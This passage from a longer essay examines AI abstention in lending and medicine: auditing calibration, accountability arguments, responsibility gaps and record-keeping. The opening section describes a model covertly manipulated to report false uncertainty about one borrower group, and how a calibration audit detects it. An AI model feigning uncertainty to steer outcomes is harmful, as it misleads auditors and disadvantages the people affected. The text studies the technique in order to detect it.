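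A dishonest lender might try to show the auditor a different model or invent the confidence scores. The audit prevents this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing the information behind it. The lender proves that the scores came from the deployed model without showing the auditor how the model works. This would be particularly useful to a public authority whose supplier, like the one in *Bridges*, wants to keep its software secret.

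The table shows four of their tests. The calibration gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last column gives this gap for the confidence band that contained the false doubt.

| Prediction | Accuracy, honest model | Accuracy, manipulated model | Gap, honest model | Gap, manipulated model | Gap in affected band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
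| Loan repayment | 91.7% | 91.8% | 0.9 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Income | 85.0% | 84.9% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Age, from a face | 56.9% | 57.0% | 6.7 | 17.3 | 32.9 |
| Type of object in a picture | 84.0% | 83.9% | 6.6 | 18.2 | 58.5 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so an audit of accuracy alone would have found nothing. The calibration gap at least doubled in every test. Checking each band separately matters most for the loan model, whose average gap of 2.9 points might not worry an auditor.

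The loan audit took 0.42 seconds per reference case on a laptop, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. The face model audit took an estimated 333 seconds per case, so 10,000 cases would take more than five weeks. Auditing large models may therefore require more computers or fewer reference cases.

The audit also depends on having the right reference cases. In the loan test, the false doubt affected borrowers under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to improve their homes. They made up about 2% of the data, so a random sample of 1,000 cases would include only about 20 of them. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these borrowers from the reference data. An auditor can collect cases independently, which is expensive, or trust the lender to supply a representative set. Neither set will include outcomes for applicants who never got a loan.

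An honest lender may fail the audit simply because its model is badly calibrated, so failure does not prove dishonesty. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate further. The effect on applicants may be the same either way, and under the Equality Act an honest lender would still have to justify a threshold that put one group at a disadvantage.

A lender can also pass the audit and still use abstention as a pretext. If its model's predictions for minority applicants really are uncertain, the lender can leave those applicants' files unopened and blame the software without falsifying anything.

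Abstention can hide bias even when nobody intends it to. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit that found no demographic effect in a decision model, partly because the model could answer "don't know". In another study it describes, removing that option turned abstentions into confident stereotyped answers. An auditor who examined only the lender's approvals and rejections could likewise miss bias. To find it, she would also have to compare how often each group is referred, how long its members wait and how many eventually get a loan.

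## Whether abstention preserves or narrows accountability

Supporters of abstention believe that it leaves hard decisions to a person who can explain them. Critics believe that it gives the organisation a person to blame for those decisions and distracts attention from the ones the system makes alone. Both arguments depend on assumptions that an auditor could check.

### The argument that abstention preserves accountability

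A lender that leaves its uncertain applications to Anna, the officer with an hour for each file, could defend the practice with three premises:

1. A decision is accountable only if somebody could have decided otherwise and can give reasons for it.
2. If software has to answer a question when it does not know the answer, nobody fits that description.
3. If the software abstains and the lender refers the case to a person, somebody does.

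The first premise is too strict if "somebody" has to be an individual. Bovens's definition allows the actor to be an organisation. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a white paper in which Daniel Gervais and John Nay point out that judges infer intent from conduct, attribute it to corporations that have no minds, and hold employers responsible for what their employees do. The law can therefore attribute what software does to its developer, deployer or user without treating the software as a legal person.

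An organisation can also give reasons. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that people can accept morally controversial decisions by unelected officials and regulated companies if there is democratic oversight and the decision-makers offer reasonable justifications that others can contest. Suppose a lender automatically rejects everyone who asks to borrow more than five times their income. It can defend that rule to an ombudsman even though nobody reviewed the application, and the applicant can challenge the rule or prove that the lender got her income wrong. But the lender can't explain why her circumstances did not justify an exception, because nobody considered them. An individual decision-maker is therefore essential only where the applicant is entitled to individual consideration, as she is when German law gives discretion to an official.

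It is hard to define when someone "could have decided otherwise." Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count a person as responsible for an outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In one of their examples, a death row prisoner can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible under this definition. The governor could not have overruled the board, and the board could not have guaranteed mercy because the governor might have refused. A lender creates the same gap in responsibility when a large loan needs approval from both Anna and a credit committee. If Anna wrongly rejects the application, she can say that the committee might have rejected it anyway.

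Most people would still expect Anna to explain herself, so the definition is too strict. Jiang and Naumov attribute the underlying principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, but he stated it in 1969 to reject it. He imagined a man who does something for his own reasons, while somebody else stands ready to force him to do it if he hesitates. The man could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it. Likewise, if Anna rejects the translator carelessly, the fact that her manager would have reversed an approval does not excuse her. The first premise depends on her having considered the case and being able to give her own reasons.

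The second premise leaves out the people who required the software to answer. According to *Instrumental Robots*, designers and users who know that they can't predict how an AI system will perform a task are responsible for choosing to use it anyway, and if the task is dangerous, that choice is reckless. A lender that does not let its software abstain has chosen to automate guesses and can be asked to justify that choice.

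Another problem with the second premise is that it applies to confident answers too. When the software rejects an applicant with 95% confidence, nobody reads her file. If a forced guess is unaccountable because no person decided, so is her rejection, and the argument supports human review of every application. A supporter of abstention could reply that confident answers are right more often. That is a good reason to automate them, but the applicant still has nobody who can explain her rejection.

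The third premise is true only if the lender actually refers the case and the reviewer has effective authority. Ben could have decided otherwise, but he had only three minutes and a one-page summary, so he has few reasons to give for his decision.

A weaker version of the argument holds despite these objections. Referral can add a person who can explain an individual decision, which helps when a general rule would not be enough of an explanation. The lender must still explain why it automated the other decisions.

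### Algorithmic resignation

Bhatt and Sargeant develop the argument that abstention preserves accountability into a policy for whole organisations, which they call *algorithmic resignation*. The organisation decides in advance where its staff should work without AI, and builds those limits into the system instead of punishing misuse afterwards.

An organisation may consider who is using the system, as well as uncertainty, when deciding whether to withhold its help. A junior doctor might benefit from a prediction more than a senior one, although the organisation might nudge an overconfident senior doctor to look at it too. The organisation may also follow professional rules, for instance by letting paralegals use a chatbot for routine tasks but not lawyers for legal advice. The policy therefore covers refusals as well as abstentions. It also includes warnings, which Bhatt and Sargeant recommend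 where withholding help would be too drastic or unfair to some staff.

They say that the organisation has to choose the threshold beyond which its staff get no prediction, creating what they call a "veil of selectivity". This answers one objection to the simple version of the argument, because it makes the organisation responsible for a deliberate choice instead of relying on the reviewer alone. They also expect disagreements over that choice. A hospital might want to use AI widely for efficiency, while an insurer might worry about the cost of overuse. An auditor should therefore ask whose interests the threshold serves.

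In most of the examples given for an abstention policy, AI assists a person who decides every case. When the system withholds its prediction, that person loses some help but would have decided the case anyway. At a lender whose software decides 800 of 1,000 applications alone, a person reads a file only if the software withholds its prediction. The policy does much less for accountability there, unless the lender also explains why it leaves the 800 to the software.

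Bhatt and Sargeant also expect resignation to improve an organisation's reputation by showing good faith. They may well be right, but a lender could gain that reputation by advertising its human reviewers while giving each of them 140 files a day. Bhatt and Sargeant do not test whether resignation makes organisations more accountable.

### The argument that abstention narrows accountability

The critics' argument has four premises:

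1. The deployer sets the threshold and so chooses which cases it automates.
2. The referred cases are harder, so a larger share of the decisions on them are wrong.
3. People blame whoever decided last.
4. Nobody examines the decisions that the system makes confidently.

A deployer can use abstention to shift blame to its reviewers while its own choices and the system's confident errors go unexamined.

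The first premise is usually true of a threshold added to a finished model, though the developer may have set the threshold instead of the deployer. A dishonest deployer can go further and make its model report false uncertainty about people the deployer wants to avoid. The second premise is also plausible, because in the earlier calculation the officers had a higher error rate than the system even when referral worked well.

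Another of Jiang and Naumov's examples helps explain the third premise. A dance team of one woman and two men will be disqualified unless the woman and at least one man wear the same colour to the opening ceremony. If all three choose at once and arrive in different colours, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible under the definition. If the men choose first and the woman sees their choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

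When a lender's system refers a file to a human reviewer who then makes a mistake, there is some reason to blame the reviewer, who had the last chance to prevent it. But looking only at that last decision leaves out who arranged for the reviewer to decide last, which files the reviewer received and how much time there was for each.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways blame can go wrong. In *scapegoating*, people redirect it to a convenient target. An *accountability sink* is a system, such as a dense bureaucracy, that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer. Referral can produce either. Ben's name on a bad rejection makes him a convenient target, whereas an application that expires in a queue without an owner may leave nobody to question. The paper also cites research arguing that some organisations benefit from being unaccountable and exploit it.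 Its own evidence, from 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals, helps identify these problems but can't show how common they are among lenders or hospitals.

The fourth premise is partly wrong about the law. Under EU and UK data protection law, an applicant the software rejects may have safeguards that a referred applicant lacks. But most of those safeguards help only if she uses them. She may assume the software was right, and a borrower it wrongly approved is unlikely to complain until he is in debt. Many errors will stay hidden unless the deployer or a regulator checks confident decisions without waiting for complaints.

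Defenders of abstention can reply that the deployer remains liable for its staff. If a radiologist negligently misreads a referred scan, the hospital usually pays. This is a good answer to the claim that abstention lets the hospital avoid paying, but it doesn't show that anyone will question the threshold at which the software abstains. The patient's lawyers only need to prove that the radiologist was negligent, so the case can end without the hospital explaining why its software sent her more scans than she could read.

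According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, California's AB 316 has, since January 2026, stopped anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, so under this law too, the developer of the scan software can still blame the radiologist.

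A better reply is that a court or regulator can review the decision to set a threshold, as in the negligence claims described earlier. On this view, a hospital that uses an abstaining system has one more thing to explain. This reply depends on whether the court or regulator can find out who set the threshold, what they knew and whether anyone reconsidered it. A lender that kept its supplier's default might claim that nobody there had set a threshold.

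### Where a threshold falls among human choices

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way of tracing such choices. His paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* summarises it. He divides the choices behind an AI system into five layers, and a threshold can belong to any of them:

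- *Objective.* Somebody chooses what the system should optimise. A developer that builds a penalty for abstaining into the training sets a threshold here.
- *Training and alignment.* Developers choose the data, design and feedback. If these choices make the model overconfident, a 90% threshold lets through cases that should have gone to a person, although nobody touched the threshold.
- *Deployment.* Somebody chooses the system's users, permissions and safeguards. A lender that attaches a 90% threshold to a model it bought does so here.
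- *The user's instructions.* A person who tells a language model to answer only if it is 90% sure sets a threshold for that question.
- *Ongoing care.* The organisation monitors the system and responds to problems. A lender that keeps the same threshold through a recession has made a choice here as well.

The lender that kept its supplier's default is therefore accountable for choosing to deploy the system with that setting, and for any failure to notice that the setting worked badly.

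Hilbert then asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how the applicable law should divide responsibility. Suppose a lender's operations manager lowers the threshold from 90% to 70% to clear a backlog, and the software wrongly rejects applicants whom it would previously have referred. The manager made the decision, and more errors were foreseeable. A court would also consider whether she had a reasonable alternative, such as hiring temporary staff. If the developer knew that the model was overconfident and said nothing, it shares responsibility. Hilbert does not claim that this method can produce exact percentages of fault.

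Hilbert identifies four obstacles to enforcement. Several companies may have contributed to the harm, the evidence may be inside an opaque system, the system may change, and lawsuits are slow. All four apply to abstention thresholds. By the time an applicant complains, the lender may have changed its threshold and kept no record of the old one. To address the evidence problem, Hilbert suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the law could presume a company was careless unless it proves that it took adequate care. Lenders would then have a reason to record their thresholds.

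His framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that courts would reach better results with it. It still helps with the narrowing argument, because it shows that a forum has no reason to stop at the last person who decided. It is less helpful for someone like the rejected loan applicant, who can trace every choice and still have no legal claim for her loss.

### Responsibility gaps and tragic choices

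Hilbert assumes that human choices lie behind every AI system and that responsibility can be traced to them. Writers on *responsibility gaps* doubt that it always can. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) traces this debate to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that when a machine learns to behave in ways no person can predict, nobody may be able to bear responsibility for what it does. *Instrumental Robots* answers that people can be responsible for relying on something they know to be unpredictable. Similarly, *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation, not to complexity. A threshold is part of that structure because it determines which decisions the deployer delegates to the machine and which it keeps for its staff.

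Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps in 2021. The preserving and narrowing arguments are mostly about different ones:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. Referral may only appear to close it. Ben's name is on the rejection, but he may not deserve much blame.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when nobody can explain their conduct to the people it affected. Anna can close this gap for the translator.
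- A *public accountability gap* exists when officials can't explain a decision to a public forum. A reviewer's reasons help, but a parliament or an auditor would also want the reasons for the threshold.
- An *active responsibility gap* exists when people don't recognise a duty to prevent harm. The manager who lowers the threshold to clear a backlog may think of it as a staffing matter and never consider the applicants.

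The argument that abstention preserves accountability is most convincing for moral accountability, while the argument that it narrows accountability is most convincing for culpability and active responsibility. When a reviewer is named, people may see no need to look for anyone else who is responsible.

The philosopher John Danaher challenges the assumption, shared by both arguments, that a responsibility gap is always bad. In a tragic choice, every option sacrifices something important, and even the best one leaves the person who chose it with a moral burden. People can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, accept the burden, or delegate the choice. Danaher argues that each response has drawbacks, and that delegating some tragic choices to machines may be the best response because it does not simply pass the burden to another person.

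Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with equally strong claims. Its model rates them almost equally and abstains. A surgeon then has to choose between them, although no further test would show that either has a better claim. She may feel for years that she condemned the patient she did not choose. If Danaher is right, sending her the case may be cruel and do nothing to improve the decision.

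This argument counts against only some referrals. A model may also give two patients equal scores because it lacks a test result, and a surgeon who can order the test should see the case. Most loan applications aren't tragic in Danaher's sense either, because the difficulty is usually a missing fact about the applicant. The software would have to distinguish a conflict of values from a lack of evidence, which a single confidence score does not do.

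Even in the tragic case, where two patients have equal claims, the hospital can spare the surgeon the choice and remain accountable. It could announce in advance that it will draw lots in such cases. Nobody would have to choose between the patients, and the hospital could still explain and defend the lottery. A machine that chose for reasons nobody understood would spare the surgeon equally well, but its use would be harder to defend. Danaher gives a good reason for not always requiring an individual to decide, but his argument doesn't remove the need for an accountable organisation.

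### A claim that accountability can become impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further than Matthias and claim to prove that, under certain conditions, no way of assigning responsibility to individual participants can be legitimate. If they are right, referring cases to a person might achieve nothing in some systems.

They set four requirements:

- Only participants who causally contributed to an outcome may bear responsibility for it.
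- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one participant must have more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and machines. For each machine, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply its independence in acting by its independence in forming beliefs, both measured from 0 to 1. Let Λ be the lowest result among the machines in the loop. They argue that no participant can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. If there are *n* participants, their shares add up to at most

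*n* × (1 − Λ),

which is less than 100% whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

For example, suppose Anna and the lender's software form a loop, and the software scores 0.8 on both kinds of independence. Then Λ is 0.64, and Anna and the software can each bear at most 36% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 72%, so at least 28% belongs to nobody. In a loop of two, this gap appears when Λ exceeds 0.5, a limit that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the accountability horizon.

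The theorem does not cover ordinary referral, because the case goes from the software to Anna and does not come back. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that such one-way arrangements remain governable no matter how autonomous the machine is. A loop would exist if the software observed and adapted to Anna's decisions while both were still working on the same cases.

Even for loops, several of the assumptions are doubtful. The second requirement, which caps responsibility at how foreseeable the harm was, would surprise most lawyers. If a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone on his way home and does so, it limits his responsibility to 1%. Unless other people could foresee the collision much better, most of the responsibility belongs to nobody, even though the case involves no AI. Courts instead ask whether he should have foreseen this kind of harm, and can hold him fully liable even if it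 was unlikely.

The proof also needs a further assumption to hold for common outcomes. It shows that a participant's information reveals little about the outcome, and concludes that she can predict the outcome only with low probability. But if 95% of borrowers repay, Anna can predict repayment with 95% probability while knowing nothing about this borrower or the software.

The theorem also assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcomes in question. This excludes the people who matter most to the narrowing argument, such as a manager who changes what the software does by setting the threshold. The theorem also counts the software as a participant that can bear responsibility, so even a "legitimate" assignment could give a third of the responsibility to a machine that cannot justify itself to an ombudsman or pay compensation.

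Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that these tests check only whether the model is internally consistent. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a group can count as the cause of an outcome, and courts already treat companies this way. The theorem is therefore a weak basis for claiming that a lender or hospital cannot be held accountable. Designers can still use its distinction between loops and one-way review. For example, if the lender retrains its software on Anna's decisions, the software could learn her mistakes and repeat them with high confidence.

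### Moving coverage from 100% to zero

A simple calculation shows where each argument holds when a lender changes its coverage. Suppose the lender with 1,000 applications a month has a total of 200 loan officer hours to spend on them. It can change the threshold but not the number of officers.

As before, the software would get 74 of the 1,000 files wrong, including 24 of the 800 it is most confident about. Suppose it would also get 8 of the most confident 500 wrong, and 54 of the most confident 950. The 200 files it is least confident about are hard, and the others are easy. Officers spend ten minutes on each easy file they receive and get 5% of these wrong. They divide the remaining time among the hard files, where their error rate is 8% with an hour each, 10% with 45 minutes and 20% with 20 minutes. On the 50 hardest files, they get 10% wrong however long they spend.

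| Coverage | Files referred | Time available per hard file | System's errors | Officers' errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None | 74 | 0 | 74 |
| 95% | 50 | 4 hours | 54 | 5 | 59 |
| 80% | 200 | 1 hour | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| 50% | 500 | 45 minutes | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 0 | 80 | 80 |

If the lender starts with full automation and lowers coverage to 80%, the argument that abstention preserves accountability looks right. Total errors fall from 74 to 40. An officer who read the file can explain 16 of those 40, so errors in files that nobody read fall from 74 to 24.

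A lender that starts with no automation and raises coverage to 80% also halves its errors. But software now wrongly decides the cases of 24 applicants whose files an officer would at least have opened before. The narrowing argument is right about this loss. Much of the disagreement about abstention therefore depends on what the lender would otherwise have done, because abstention adds human review to a fully automated system but removes some from an office where people decide every case.

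Two parts of the narrowing argument also depend on coverage. Unexamined confident errors are mainly a problem when coverage is high, while blame falls mostly on the officers when it is low. At 50% coverage, for example, the officers account for 35 of the 43 errors.

The argument that abstention preserves accountability is harder to sustain in the last row of the table, where nothing is automated. A person decides every case, but the officers have only 20 minutes for files that deserve an hour. More of the decisions are made by a named person, but the explanations for the hardest ones probably get worse. The lender could give every hard file an hour by paying for 333 hours instead of 200. The officers would then make 56 errors, still more than at 80% coverage, because in this example the software is better than they are at easy files.

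The best coverage therefore depends on what the person is there to do. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* separates safety from accountability and argues that, if the purpose is safety, the person's place in the process should depend only on evidence about what works. On these figures, a lender that wants the fewest errors would choose 80% coverage, while one that wants a person accountable for every decision would choose 0% and have to justify twice as many errors to its applicants.

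These figures are invented, and the best coverage would differ with less accurate software or slower officers. The lender also chooses how many officers to employ. An auditor who examines the threshold without asking about staffing could blame the software for a problem that the lender created by hiring too few people.

### Records that would show which argument holds

Whether abstention preserves or narrows accountability at a particular organisation is partly a factual question, and four kinds of record would help answer it.

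| Record | What would support the preserving argument | What would support the narrowing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the threshold | A named manager can justify it with evidence about errors and staffing | Nobody knows who set it, or it changes whenever the queue grows |
| Reason for each abstention | The reason is specific, and the case goes to someone who can deal with it | Every file says "low confidence" and goes to whoever is free |
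| Reviewer's reasons | They refer to facts in the file, and some reviewers ask for more evidence | They repeat stock phrases or merely mention the abstention |
| Random sample of decided cases | Officers check them regularly, and the lender acts on what they find | Nobody checks them unless an applicant complains |

The *threshold owner* should record each threshold value and the date it took effect, which costs the calculation included, and how many referred cases the staff could handle. The record would show if the lender had included its own losses but not the applicants'. It would also help answer Hilbert's question of whose decision was involved, including when a supplier chose the value.

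The lender should record whether the system abstained because evidence was missing, the evidence conflicted, the case was unusual or the system lacked permission to decide. Some systems can't identify the reason, in which case the lender should record it as unknown rather than invent one. The lender should also keep the withheld prediction so that an auditor can later compare it with the officer's decision.

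A reviewer's reasons are more useful alongside a record of what the reviewer saw and how long the review lasted. Without that record, a brief explanation can look lazy even if the reviewer had only three minutes for the case. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* recommends that hospitals keep similar records, including version histories, time-stamped audit trails, indicators of uncertainty, and a short reason whenever a clinician overrides the system.

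The sample of decided cases has to be random and large enough to include some of the software's errors. If the software decides 800 applications and gets 24 wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain none of the errors more than half the time. A sample of 100 will contain about three on average, and none only about 4% of the time. At ten minutes a file, checking 100 would take about 17 hours. If that time were taken from the 200 hard files, each would get five minutes less. The officers should not see the software's answer until they have written down their own. They will still miss some errors, because some files give no sign that the borrower will lose his job.

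Records can also protect the organisation. If managers read the reviewers' reasons only after something goes wrong, Ben's notes will mostly be used as evidence against him. These four records also don't show whom people blame, which is the third premise of the narrowing argument. To find that out, an auditor would have to read the complaint and disciplinary files and see whether anyone ever questioned the owner of the threshold.
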